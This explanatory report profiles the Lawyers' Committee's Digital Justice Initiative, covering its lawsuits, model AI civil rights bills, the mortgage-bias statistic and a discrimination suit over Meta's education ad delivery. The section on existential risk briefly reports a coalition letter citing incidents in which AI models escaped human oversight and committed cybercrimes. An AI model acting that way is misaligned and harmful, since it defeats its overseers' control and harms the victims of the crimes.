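# The Digital Justice Initiative of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law

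## How the initiative began, who runs it and what it works on

The Digital Justice Initiative is the technology programme of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a nonprofit racial justice organisation in Washington, D.C. David Brody, a lawyer who had worked on internet privacy at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), launched it in 2019. Leah Frazier, who came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has directed it since 2025. Its lawyers hold that biased algorithms and the misuse of personal data can violate people's civil rights, just as discrimination by a landlord or employer can, and they sue, lobby and publish on that basis.

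The parent organisation is much older, dating from 1963, when President John F. Kennedy asked lawyers in private practice to help fight racial discrimination. Private lawyers still do much of its legal work. In a June 2026 job advertisement, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) said its cases had received more than a million hours of free legal work over the past decade, equivalent to roughly fifty people working full time throughout. Without that help, a nonprofit's technology programme would struggle to take on Meta or the federal government.

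### Some legal terms

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. For example, a landlord might tell a Black applicant that a flat has gone, then show it to a white applicant an hour later. Disparate impact occurs when a rule or tool that looks neutral has an unjustified worse effect on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. If a warehouse requires a high-school diploma for stacking boxes, the diploma has nothing to do with the job, and the rule screens out far more Black applicants than white ones, the employer may be liable even if nobody there thought about race. Arguments about algorithms are often about disparate impact, because software rarely contains an instruction to treat Black people worse. Not every civil rights statute lets people sue over disparate impact.

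A public accommodation is a business or facility open to the public. Civil rights laws forbid these places from discriminating among their customers, so a restaurant cannot seat white families and turn Black ones away. The law is much less settled on whether a website is a public accommodation.

A private right of action lets a harmed person sue under a law without waiting for a government agency. A tenant who lacks this right can't take her landlord to court under that law, so she has to file a complaint and hope that an official takes it up. There are now fewer officials to do so. In *Remedies Abandoned*, a Human Rights Watch report covering January 2025 to the spring of 2026, Walk (2026) found that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost about 75 percent of its attorneys. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, had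 its lowest staffing in over 40 years.

Section 230 is a 1996 US law that shields online services from most liability for content that others provide. If a customer posts a false and damaging review of a plumber, the plumber can sue the customer but generally not the review site.

### The launch in 2019

Brody started out as a fellow at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, and clerked for two judges in the District of Columbia. According to his Lawyers' Committee staff biography, *David Brody*, he helped write federal rules at the FCC protecting broadband customers' privacy. He came to civil rights work from privacy law, and the initiative he founded has always treated the two as one subject.

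In February 2019 the Lawyers' Committee signed a coalition letter on data-driven discrimination, which the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights published as *Over 40 Civil Rights, Civil Liberties, and Consumer Groups Call on Congress* (2019). In March it published a model privacy bill with Free Press Action, a media advocacy group. In the announcement from Free Press (2019), Kristen Clarke, then executive director of the Lawyers' Committee, argued that civil rights laws had dealt with discrimination in brick-and-mortar commerce and that their drafters never meant to leave out digital commerce. She said Congress should therefore forbid companies to use personal data to discriminate in employment, housing, lending, education, insurance and voting. The bill also required audits for discriminatory data processing and allowed individuals, as well as state and federal authorities, to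 enforce it. The Lawyers' Committee has since released another model bill, the Online Civil Rights Act.

Some of the initiative's work is older than its name. Brody seems to have organised and named a line of cases that lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee had already begun. The initiative's web page lists a brief in *Nwanguma v. Trump*, a case about violence against protesters at a 2016 campaign rally, and *Dumpson v. Ade*, which has a 2018 docket number. Taylor Dumpson was the first Black woman to serve as student body president of American University. After someone hung nooses on the campus, a neo-Nazi website singled her out and its followers sent her threats. The court awarded her more than $725,000 and held that online harassment can unlawfully interfere with a person's equal enjoyment of public accommodations, a ruling that the Lawyers' Committee describes as the first of its kind in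 the country.

### Money and staff

The largest grant on public record, over $1 million, came from the Democracy Fund, a foundation that supports work on elections and public institutions. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law did not date its announcement, but described itself as "in its 58th year", which suggests 2021. Paul Waters of the Democracy Fund hoped the partnership would make social media companies liable for their harms, curb the worst of their business model and force them to operate differently. This goes well beyond asking companies to obey existing discrimination law, and Section 230 is a direct obstacle to such liability. In the same announcement, Brody gave a narrower aim of stopping "digital redlining", a term that recalls the twentieth-century practice of denying mortgages and other services to people in Black neighbourhoods. The modern version would use personal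 data where lenders once used the neighbourhood.

More recent evidence of the initiative's funding is indirect. A 2026–2027 post with the initiative, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Externally Funded Fellowship 2026*, depends on outside money, as its title indicates. The director's job also includes fundraising. The committee's advertisement for that job, *Director, Digital Justice Initiative*, lists duties from managing grants to overseeing trials and appeals, with a salary of $140,000 to $192,000. The director supervises attorneys, legal support staff, fellows and interns, but the advertisement gives no headcount.

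Brody was "senior counsel and fellow for privacy and technology" when the Democracy Fund money arrived. He was managing attorney by 17 April 2024, when he testified to a House subcommittee (Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2024), and an event biography, *David Brody*, later gave his title as director. The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law advertised for a new director on 8 February 2025 in *Director, Digital Justice Initiative* (2025). When EPIC (2026) welcomed Brody to its board on 2 January 2026, it described him as the founding director who had begun a sabbatical "earlier this year", presumably 2025. He did not go back, and CS&S, another nonprofit on whose board he sits, now describes him as a former director of the initiative and as "a nonprofit founder and executive director", without naming the nonprofit.

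Frazier, the initiative's second director, had arrived by August 2025, when Weingarten (2025) reported the move in *Frazier joins Lawyers’ Committee on Civil Rights Under Law*. Like the first director, she learned this kind of work at a federal regulator. She had spent most of her legal career at the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, where she advised its former chair Lina Khan. The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law gave most prominence to her case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to pick out suspected shoplifters, in a way that disproportionately harmed women and Black, Asian and Latino customers. The case closely resembles those the initiative looks for, in which an ordinary business uses a tool that looks neutral but produces worse results for some groups of customers.

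Damon Hewitt, president and executive director of the Lawyers' Committee, has formal control over the initiative's agenda, since its director sends priorities and annual plans to him and other senior managers for approval. He also speaks publicly for the initiative, most visibly on internet access.

### Areas of work and methods

The initiative calls algorithmic discrimination a top priority. It is concerned about algorithms used in decisions on jobs, housing, credit, health care, policing and public benefits, where a badly tested system can repeat old inequities on a large scale. Its staff also work on privacy law, online voter suppression and online hate. They sometimes join the Lawyers' Committee's other programmes in free speech cases, such as the suit on behalf of Black Lives Matter protesters whom police drove from Lafayette Square in Washington in June 2020.

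The initiative makes two arguments about facial recognition. The first is that many of the tools are less accurate for people with darker skin, especially women. A vendor can answer this by improving its product. The second is that even a tool that does not itself discriminate does harm if it makes a discriminatory system more efficient, for instance by helping police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely. Improving the tool would not answer this objection, because it concerns the people using the tool, and a defender of the technology could fairly reply that the remedy should apply to them.

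The initiative works through litigation, policy advocacy and public education, of which litigation is the most visible. Its lawyers have sued over robocalls that tried to frighten Black voters in 2020, and they now represent the plaintiff in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*, a case about which college advertisements different users see. Its policy advocacy includes drafting bills, supporting others such as the AI Civil Rights Act, and taking evidence to regulators. In 2020 the staff briefed the FCC on a neo-Nazi who aimed racist and antisemitic robocalls at communities and political candidates of colour, and the FCC fined him nearly $13 million. As part of its public education work, the organisation created a page titled *Netroots Nation 2025* for that year's meeting of Netroots Nation, a gathering of progressive activists. The page asked people for their views on AI to help shape the organisation's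 advocacy and lawsuits. *Litigation, Democracy, and the Expanding Work of Civil Rights Leadership* (2026) notes that in early 2026 the organisation opened a page on Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition and data-search tool that immigration officers reportedly use in the field.

### Internet access and the digital equity suit

When Frazier took the job, the first problem on her list was the digital divide, the gap between people who have a usable internet connection and the skills to use it and people who do not. Weeks later, the Lawyers' Committee took the issue to court, suing the Trump administration on behalf of the National Digital Inclusion Alliance (NDIA), a nonprofit that trains "digital navigators" to help people get online. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Digital Inclusion Alliance v. Trump* gives the filing date as 7 October 2025.

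Congress passed the Digital Equity Act in 2021 with $2.75 billion to spend, about half for states and half for a competition among cities, nonprofits and other applicants. The money was meant to help eight "covered populations", including veterans, older people, rural residents, people with disabilities and members of racial or ethnic minorities. In January 2025 NDIA won over $25 million from the competitive half, payable over five years, and planned to reach more than 30,000 people through thirteen local partnerships, but it never received the money. On 8 May President Trump announced that the Act was unconstitutional and that he was ending its programmes. He had called the programme "RACIST and ILLEGAL", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Ending of $2.5 Billion Digital Equity Grant Draws Suit* (2025). NDIA's termination letter came on 9 May.

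NDIA's lawyers asked the district court to restore the whole programme, on the ground that a president cannot repeal a statute alone. They did not ask for NDIA's $25 million because lawsuits to enforce contracts with the federal government must generally go to a specialist court, the Court of Federal Claims, and the Supreme Court has recently sent disputes over individual grants there too. This choice allowed the case to continue, but even a complete victory would only give NDIA the chance to compete again.

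The government largely conceded the question of presidential power. In *National Digital Inclusion Alliance v. Trump* (2026), Judge John D. Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that the government agreed, at that stage of the case, that a president may not cancel laws over a policy disagreement. The government argued instead that the competitive programme was unlawful because one of the eight groups it covered was defined by race. US courts apply strict scrutiny to any racial classification by government, which means it must serve a compelling interest and go no further than that interest requires. A government lawyer told the court that Congress had identified nothing close to a specific instance of discrimination in the broadband industry. Senator Ted Cruz had made a similar objection in late 2024, before Trump returned to office.

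The Act addresses a real gap. In *Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars*, KFF Health News cited 2025 Pew Research Center polling in which 81 percent of white adults had broadband at home, compared with 71 percent of Black adults and 68 percent of Hispanic adults. The Act also did not require any grantee to serve a particular group, or to serve one group at another's expense. But while such disparities might help to start a disparate impact case, they do not by themselves justify a racial classification under strict scrutiny. On 15 July 2026 Bates sided with the government on that point and struck the racial category from the Act. He also held that the rest of the statute could stand without it, and he let NDIA's claim go forward. In the Lawyers' Committee's response, Hewitt welcomed those last two decisions but rejected the removal of the racial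 category. He argued that a race-conscious policy that redresses real harm is lawful, and that deleting the words will only make the disparities harder to address.

The government has promised to reopen the competition without the racial category, and the two sides have paused the case while it does so. The agency in charge, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, sought public comment on new application forms in August (NTIA, 2026). In late October the government told the judge that it was on track to open the round in December (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA 'On Track' for December Digital Equity Funding Round*). NDIA must apply again. Its partners have been waiting since early 2025. One of them, a community agency in north-western Ohio, has navigators who teach at ten rural senior centres and help homeless and unemployed people search for housing and work online. The suit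 does not cover the half of the money that Congress meant for the states, including $70 million for California. When a member of Congress asked the agency's head in June how it would handle those grants, she declined to answer.

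## The case for treating AI bias and data misuse as civil rights violations

The initiative's argument starts with the records that companies use to build software such as tenant-screening tools and credit models. These records describe past tenants and borrowers, and in the United States they reflect decades of segregation and unequal lending. Brody, in *House Energy & Commerce Subcommittee Issues Testimony From Lawyers' Committee*, argued in April 2024 that an algorithm searching for correlations will often treat the long-term effects of discrimination as a person's own traits. For example, a woman may have a thin credit history because no bank would lend to her parents, but the model treats it as a fact about her. A model that many lenders license can do this to almost everyone who applies, far more people than one prejudiced loan officer could reach.

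Companies need personal data to sort people this way. Brody described how they log clicks and habits, infer someone's race or religion (or find a stand-in for it), and choose which products that person sees and at what price. If they gathered less data, he said, many of these harms would not happen or would be far harder to cause. In excerpts that the Lawyers' Committee released, he said "privacy rights are civil rights" because privacy "ensures that who we are cannot be used against us unfairly".

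Privacy rules alone would not achieve the initiative's goals. A mortgage lender has to know an applicant's income and debts, and those numbers reflect the history that Brody described. Strict privacy rules can even make discrimination harder to detect, because nobody can test a model for racial bias without knowing or guessing the race of the people it was used to evaluate. The initiative's lawyers have addressed both problems in their drafting by pairing limits on data with a ban on discriminatory results and by letting companies process personal data to test for bias.

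The initiative holds that even an accurate tool is discriminatory if it makes a discriminatory practice more efficient, and it applies this view to facial recognition. Deciding whether a tool discriminates therefore requires examining the practice it is used in as well as its accuracy, and the initiative's model legislation is written to allow that.

### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law says on the campaign page for its *AI Civil Rights Act* that the algorithms behind mortgage decisions turned down Black applicants "up to 80% more often" than comparable white ones. Brody gave Congress nearly the same figure. It comes from a 2021 investigation by Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner of The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that covers technology companies.

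Martinez and Kirchner analysed public records of more than two million applications for conventional home-purchase loans in 2019. They controlled for 17 factors, according to an excerpt published by the advocacy group Public Citizen. Lenders were 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white applicants. The figure was 70 percent for Native American applicants, 50 percent for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 40 percent for Latino applicants.

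The study measured lenders' decisions rather than algorithms, because the records show that a lender refused a loan but not whether software or a person made the choice. Inman (2021), a property trade publication, was therefore making an inference when it reported that algorithms were "likely to blame". Martinez told Marketplace (2021) that biased algorithms were one crucial driver and that a human element remained. The Markup's headline suggested more strongly that algorithms were to blame, referring to a secret bias hidden in mortgage-approval algorithms. Senator Ron Wyden also took that view when promoting an earlier algorithm bill, The Markup (2022) reported.

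Lenders had long objected that studies like this one leave out financial factors that would explain the gap, a complaint that Homeownership Matters' *A secret bias against Blacks exists in mortgage approval algorithms* mentions. Martinez and Kirchner partly addressed it by including newly released data that the industry had said would account for the disparities. But the public records still omit credit scores, which matter a great deal to lenders, and some of the 80 percent may reflect them. The initiative could answer that credit scores are themselves a product of past discrimination. That may well be true, but it would mean that much of the bias arises before the mortgage algorithm is used.

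The words "up to" are also wrong, but they understate the disparity. Eighty percent was the national figure for Black applicants, and in Chicago lenders were 2.5 times as likely to reject them as similar white applicants, according to The Markup's *Investigations and Tools*. The campaign could accurately say that lenders refused Black applicants 80 percent more often than white applicants with similar recorded finances. This disparity is a good reason to demand audits, which could show how much the software contributes to it.

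### The privacy bill of 2024

Brody was testifying in support of the American Privacy Rights Act, a bipartisan bill that would have banned companies from using personal data to discriminate and required them to test their algorithms for bias. He called it "an imperfect but needed bargain" and asked for changes. One exception allowed advertising aimed at "underrepresented" groups, which he thought would permit "whites only" retail adverts. The definition of an algorithm was so broad that it covered any use of a computer.

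A House subcommittee unanimously approved a draft data privacy bill on 23 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers Advance Data Privacy Bill That Brings Mixed Reviews* (2024). By late June the drafters had deleted its anti-discrimination and auditing provisions. The Lawyers' Committee, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and more than fifty other groups objected in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024). They complained that nobody had consulted them and said the bill should not advance unless the provisions were restored. In a statement reposted by the privacy site PogoWasRight, the Lawyers' Committee added that the new draft was weaker than the state laws it would displace.

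In April Brody had warned against rejecting a good bill because it was not perfect, but two months later his organisation preferred no bill to one without the civil rights provisions. The bill never became law, and in 2025 EPIC was still advising Congress on how to write a privacy statute.

### The Online Civil Rights Act

The initiative's lawyers set out what they wanted in the Lawyers' Committee's *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023), a model bill for members of Congress to borrow from. The NAACP and the National Urban League have endorsed it.

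It applies to software that uses machine learning, or something comparably complex, and plays a part in a consequential action, one that materially affects someone's access to things such as work, housing, credit, health care or voting. It covers a model that ranks tenants, even if a letting agent makes the final choice, but would not normally cover a simple formula that sorts them by income.

Section 101 forbids developers (who build an algorithm) and deployers (who use it) from discriminating or causing a disparate impact in any of these areas. It exempts self-testing for bias, as well as algorithms whose only purpose is to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity. The second exemption seems slightly inconsistent with Brody's attack on the advertising exception in the privacy bill. He would presumably distinguish widening a pool from showing an offer to only one group,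 but an advertiser could describe the same campaign either way.

Before release, a company must assess whether its algorithm could plausibly cause harm, which the bill defines as any nontrivial adverse effect. If not, the company records that finding and can stop. Otherwise it must hire an independent auditor who had no part in making the product and has no financial interest in the company. The developer's auditor examines the design, the training data and the search for less discriminatory versions. The deployer's auditor examines the planned use. Each year the deployer checks again and brings back an auditor if harm was plausible. The developer then reviews the results from its customers. The FTC receives the full reports, and the public receives summaries.

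Besides the audits, companies have a duty of care to offer only algorithms that are "safe and effective". An effective algorithm performs reasonably well and works as advertised. To count an algorithm as safe, a company must have taken reasonable measures against the harms the auditors identified and considered not releasing it.

The bill's rules on training address the privacy half of the argument. A developer may train an algorithm on someone's personal data only if that person has expressly agreed to the development of that specific algorithm, with limited exceptions such as public-interest research. Developers could still train large language models on much of what they collect from the web, because the bill's definition of personal data excludes publicly available information.

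The FTC, state authorities and harmed individuals could enforce the law. Individuals who won their cases could receive three times their losses or $15,000 per violation, whichever was greater, and arbitration clauses could not keep them out of court. Before suing, they would have to notify the FTC and their state's attorney general, who would have 60 days to decide whether to join. States could seek penalties of $15,000 per violation or 4 percent of a company's average annual revenue, whichever was greater. The bill would also remove companies' Section 230 protection for what their generative AI produces and ban the use of algorithms to deceive voters.

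The burden on small firms is a serious weakness. The audit rules don't exempt them, so a landlord with thirty flats who subscribes to a screening service is a deployer and needs her own auditor. Brody told the subcommittee that the short first check would exempt harmless tools from the remaining requirements. But losing a flat is plainly an adverse effect, so hardly any tenant-screening tool could pass that check.

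### A worked example of disparate impact

The model bill's test for disparate impact has three steps. Suppose a landlord's screening tool approves 60 of every 100 white applicants and 42 of every 100 Black applicants, and a rejected Black applicant sues the landlord.

1. She shows the difference, which is 18 approvals per hundred. She does not have to find out which part of the software caused it, because the court treats the algorithm as a whole unless the landlord proves that it can be taken apart.
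2. The landlord must show that using the tool is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, such as finding tenants who will pay the rent. If he fails, he loses.
3. If he succeeds, she can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the same interest with a smaller gap. Say she finds a version that relies on past rent payments instead of old card debts, and it approves 58 white and 53 Black applicants per hundred. The gap falls from 18 to 5.

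The first step would help plaintiffs a good deal. The ACLU of Oregon has pointed out that disparate impact claims are hard to bring partly because AI companies call their algorithms trade secrets and refuse to disclose them.

Most of the argument in a real case would probably be about the third step. The new version approves 111 of the 200 applicants, compared with 102 under the old one, though it rejects two white applicants the old one would have approved. Suppose its tenants miss 4 percent of their rent payments, up from 3 percent. The bill sets no limit on how large that increase can be before the new version stops serving the landlord's interest. A landlord could fairly complain that he can't know in advance how much extra risk a judge will expect him to accept. But developers can often train many versions of a model that are about equally accurate, and a company that never looked for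 a fairer one among them has a poor excuse.

### The AI Civil Rights Act

Senator Ed Markey put much of the model bill before Congress as the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024* (2024). He tried again on 2 December 2025 with S. 3308, and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced a companion, H.R. 6356, in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) keeps the ban on disparate impact, the independent audits, the duty to review results every year and the private right of action with its $15,000 minimum. The main differences are these:

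| | Online Civil Rights Act | AI Civil Rights Act of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | Any adverse effect that is more than trivial | An adverse effect that involves a protected characteristic, force or coercion, or a constitutional right |
| When the yearly check needs an auditor | When harm was plausible | When the deployer itself identifies harm |
| A finding that no harm is plausible | The company keeps it on file | The company sends it to the FTC |
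| Training on personal data | Requires consent | No consent rule |
| Explanations of decisions | People can demand one | The FTC studies whether to require them |
| Section 230 and generative AI | No immunity | No provision |
| Abnormally dangerous activities | Banned | No provision |

Some changes strengthen the bill, such as adding age, immigration status and veteran status to the protected characteristics and requiring companies to consult the communities an algorithm will affect. But the new yearly check is weak because the deployer, which may prefer not to find harm, decides whether to bring in an auditor. The 2025 text also no longer specifies who must prove that a fairer alternative exists, so courts would have to work out the third step of the test. Brody's organisation now campaigns for this bill even though it drops the whole title on data protection and he had told Congress that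 privacy and civil rights were inseparable.

Neither version is likely to pass in this Congress. The Senate bill has five sponsors, all Democrats, and as of September 2026 it had not moved since its introduction, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025). LegiScan also listed the House bill as still in committee. AI bills with more momentum have stalled too. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. Its sponsors will then have a Democratic majority in both houses, but the president, whose administration has retreated from disparate impact, can veto the bill.

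### Whether existential risk should come first

Many people who want AI laws are worried instead about existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and nineteen other organisations told Senate leaders in September that the most advanced systems pose catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risks. They cited incidents from that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, and asked for binding safety standards set by government.

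The argument for putting the danger of extinction first is that extinction can't be undone. A court can compensate a family for a wrongly refused mortgage, even if the money comes late. Extinction would kill everyone civil rights law protects and leave nobody to give or receive compensation. If the chance of it is even a few percent, and only a few years remain to reduce that chance, then an hour of a senator's time does more good there than almost anywhere else. Discrimination is terrible, but people will still be able to fight it in 2040 if humanity survives.

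The initiative's side can reasonably reply that these harms are already happening to people whom a lawyer can name. The harms also accumulate, because a family that could not buy a house in 2019 has missed out on its rising value ever since. In a statement from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2025), Hewitt stressed that AI tools have already disproportionately harmed Black people and other people of colour. A court can measure an approval gap and order a company to fix it, whereas estimates of extinction risk differ enormously, as do opinions about which rules would lower it. A government that puts off tackling discrimination until it has dealt with something bigger may also never return to it.

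In a summary of their *Online Civil Rights Act*, lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law described the bill as a response to "current, ongoing harms" and said it should also cope with later technology. The initiative's focus on current harms does not mean it opposes work on catastrophic risk.

The AI Civil Rights Act and the frontier AI bills regulate different things. The AI Civil Rights Act would apply whenever someone uses an algorithm, however small, in a decision about a person's job, home or loan. It would not cover a model that can break into power stations if nobody uses it for such decisions. The frontier bills focus on what the most advanced models can do, so they would not cover a landlord's screening tool. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three frontier bills, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department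 and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. The FRONTIER Act is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Under the AI Civil Rights Act, by contrast, a company certifies its own product, sends its audits to the FTC and can go ahead without permission, but people can sue if it gets things wrong. This works tolerably well for discrimination, where the victims survive, the losses are finite and the defendant can usually pay, but badly for a catastrophe. Licensing has the opposite problem, because a regulator that could examine a handful of frontier models would be overwhelmed by the tools of every landlord and employer in the country. The two approaches overlap in places.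 The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and the other two frontier bills rely on independent auditors, much as the civil rights bills do.

The 2023 model bill might have covered more catastrophic risks than its title suggests. It banned offering, licensing or using a covered algorithm "to engage in an abnormally dangerous activity". The six factors that define such an activity closely follow those that American courts apply to activities such as blasting. They include whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk and whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community. Using AI to design a pathogen would surely qualify. A plaintiff might even have argued that running a powerful enough model is abnormally dangerous in itself, and asked a judge to stop it. It would have been harder to stop a model still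 in training, because the ban covered offering, licensing and use. The judge would also have had no technical standard to apply.

The 2025 bill drops the ban on abnormally dangerous activities and no longer lists them among consequential actions, and its narrower definition of harm would exclude most accidents that affect everyone alike. Anyone worried about both kinds of harm therefore needs two laws, and nothing in the text of either kind of bill prevents Congress from passing both. The case for putting existential risk first is a strong reason to spend scarce time on the frontier bills, but not much of a reason to vote against the AI Civil Rights Act. Some organisations already work on both. Common Cause and Public Knowledge signed the 2024 letter defending the privacy bill's civil rights provisions and the 2026 letter on catastrophic risk.

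## Whether anti-discrimination law reaches platforms and their algorithms

Congress is unlikely to pass the AI Civil Rights Act soon, so the initiative's lawyers have had to work with older laws. The obvious ones are the public accommodation laws that Congress and many states enacted in the 1950s and 1960s, during the sit-ins at segregated lunch counters. These laws typically refer to a "place" of public accommodation and give examples such as hotels and theatres, so an online company can argue that it isn't a place.

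### Extending the laws online

Brody and Bickford (2020), in *Discriminatory Denial of Service*, worked out how serious this obstacle was in each state. They sorted the 50 states and Washington, D.C. as follows:

| Does the law cover online businesses? | Where, in January 2020 |
|---|---|
| Yes | California, Colorado, New Mexico, New York, Oregon |
| Probably | 17 states |
| Unclear | 14 states and D.C. |
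| Probably not | 6 states |
| No, according to the courts | Florida, New Jersey |
| No general law, online or offline | Alabama, Georgia, Mississippi, North Carolina, Texas, Virginia |

Virginia has since passed a general law. The "probably" ratings are predictions by lawyers who wanted that answer, and such predictions are hard to make. Alaska's supreme court, for example, held in 1983 that a public accommodation needs a physical location, but in 2012 it told judges to read the same civil rights law broadly. Brody and Bickford marked Alaska as unclear. They also found that 36 states and D.C. let individuals sue, which is important when government agencies are short of staff.

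The initiative then helped to change the law in two of the unclear jurisdictions. One was D.C., where Freedom Watch, a conservative group, sued Google and other companies, accusing them of suppressing right-wing views. In a friend-of-the-court brief, *Freedom Watch v. Google* (2019), the initiative's lawyers argued that the D.C. Human Rights Act does not distinguish between online and offline businesses. The statute particularly interested them because, as the Lawyers' Committee's *Freedom Watch vs. Google* notes, it is one of the few public accommodation laws that also cover disparate impact. A federal appeals court disagreed with their reading of the Act in 2020.

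In December of that year the D.C. Council amended the Act to overturn the court's reading, according to the Lawyers' Committee's *Legislation*, which says the organisation worked closely with the D.C. attorney general's office on the change. Nevada extended its law to online businesses in June 2021, after Brody worked with the sponsor and testified for the bill. These amendments can also help people who are not the initiative's allies. The D.C. Act protects political affiliation, for example, so a Republican who thought a platform had mistreated him for his party membership could now try to use it.

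### What *Dumpson v. Ade* decided

The initiative also had a precedent from August 2019, a default judgment in the American University harassment case. Brian Ade, who took part in the abuse, never answered the lawsuit, and neither did Andrew Anglin, who published the neo-Nazi website, or Anglin's company. Because they had not responded, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted the plaintiff's properly pleaded allegations in *Dumpson v. Ade* (2019). The judge checked that those allegations amounted to a violation, but no opposing lawyer raised the First Amendment or disputed the facts. Another defendant had settled. He paid nothing but apologised, went to counselling and volunteered with racial justice groups, according to the Lawyers' Committee's *Dumpson vs Ade*.

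The public accommodation was the university campus, which has restaurants, shops and a gym. Taylor Dumpson no longer felt safe there, stopped studying late and missed exams. The court held that the online abuse had interfered with her equal enjoyment of the campus. It did not have to decide whether Facebook or Twitter was itself a public accommodation. Of the roughly $725,000 awarded, $500,000 was punitive damages, about $101,000 was compensation and the rest covered legal fees and costs.

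### The complaint against Meta

*Equal Rights Center v. Meta* raises the question that *Dumpson* left open, against a defendant with the money to contest the case. The Equal Rights Center (ERC), a Washington nonprofit that tests businesses for discrimination, filed the case in the D.C. Superior Court on 11 February 2025, with lawyers from the initiative among its counsel.

The Equal Rights Center's *Complaint* (2025) explains that an advertisement reaches a Facebook or Instagram user in two stages. First, the advertiser, with Meta's help, chooses a target audience, such as everyone in D.C. under 30. Meta then chooses which people in that audience see the advertisement, a stage called ad delivery. Each time one of them scrolls to an empty slot, Meta holds an instant auction among the eligible advertisements. Its software considers the advertisers' budgets and predicts how relevant the person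 will find each advertisement. A high relevance score can beat a higher bid.

ERC alleges that race plays a role when Meta chooses which users see an advertisement. Meta knows which groups users join, who their friends are and what they do on many other websites. Its tracking code on the website of the ACT, a college entrance exam, recorded students' clicks about their ethnicity. ERC says Meta therefore disproportionately shows advertisements for for-profit colleges to Black users and advertisements for public colleges to white users. For-profit colleges often charge more and have lower graduation rates, and their students tend to leave with more debt.

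The Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements in 2022. In the settlement, Meta agreed to add a Variance Reduction System to its ad delivery, which adjusts bids when the people who see an advertisement differ too much by sex or estimated race from those eligible to see it. Meta later extended the system to job and credit advertisements, but not to education advertisements.

### The audit study

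The main evidence comes from *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024). They bought ads for pairs of real colleges, one for-profit and one public, and ran both ads at once to the same audience for 24 hours, with a budget of $50 each. The colleges in a pair were not very selective and offered online degrees, but the racial makeup of their student bodies was very different. Strayer University's students are 79 percent Black, for instance, and Colorado State's are 7 percent.

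Meta doesn't report the race of the people who see an advertisement, so the researchers used location as a substitute. They used North Carolina's public voter file, which records race, to build audiences of 15,000 Black voters from one set of media markets and 15,000 white voters from another. If Meta reported a viewer in Raleigh, that person was Black, while a viewer in Charlotte was white. The researchers then repeated the test with the regions swapped, so that a regional difference would not be mistaken for a racial one.

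They compared the share of each advertisement's viewers who were Black. Having fewer Black users online that day, or rival advertisers bidding more for white users, would affect both advertisements equally. A gap between the two shares therefore comes from how Meta's software treats the advertisements.

| Advertisements | For-profit or scrutinised college had the larger Black share | Statistically significant | Example of Black share (that college / public) |
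|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording, no faces | 6 of 6 tests | 5 of 6 | 54.0% / 46.6% |
| The colleges' real advertisements, with faces | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 54.6% / 42.4% |
| Real advertisements for colleges with past legal scrutiny | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 52.6% / 44.3% |

These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. At least 1,500 people saw each advertisement, so the first example's gap of 7.4 percentage points is about four standard errors, well above the researchers' threshold of 1.64. But the gaps are moderate. In the same example, nearly half of the people who saw the public college's advertisement were Black, so Brody's description of the practice as "racial segregation" goes too far.

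The study is strong evidence that Meta's software produced the gaps, but it can't show how. The software may have inferred people's race, or it may have learned that people with certain browsing histories click on Strayer's advertisements. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with a college's brand could affect how relevant its advertisement is. They studied voters in North Carolina and, in a supplementary test, Florida, whereas ERC is suing on behalf of users in D.C.

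### The ruling of July 2025

ERC claims that Meta violates the D.C. Human Rights Act through both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and that this is also an unfair trade practice under D.C.'s consumer protection law. It also claims that Meta deceives users by promising them the most relevant advertisements while delivering some ads partly based on race. ERC seeks an injunction, damages and civil penalties.

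Meta asked the court to dismiss the case. On 24 July 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams rejected each of its arguments in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*:

- Meta argued that ERC had no standing to sue because it had not identified the consumers it represented. Williams answered that it had, namely Black users of Facebook and Instagram in D.C., and that D.C. law lets public interest groups sue for such a class.
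- Meta argued that a narrower section of the Human Rights Act, on discriminatory advertisements, should govern the case and defeat it. Williams held that this section deals with advertisements that indicate some people will be refused service. ERC's complaint is about who gets to see them.
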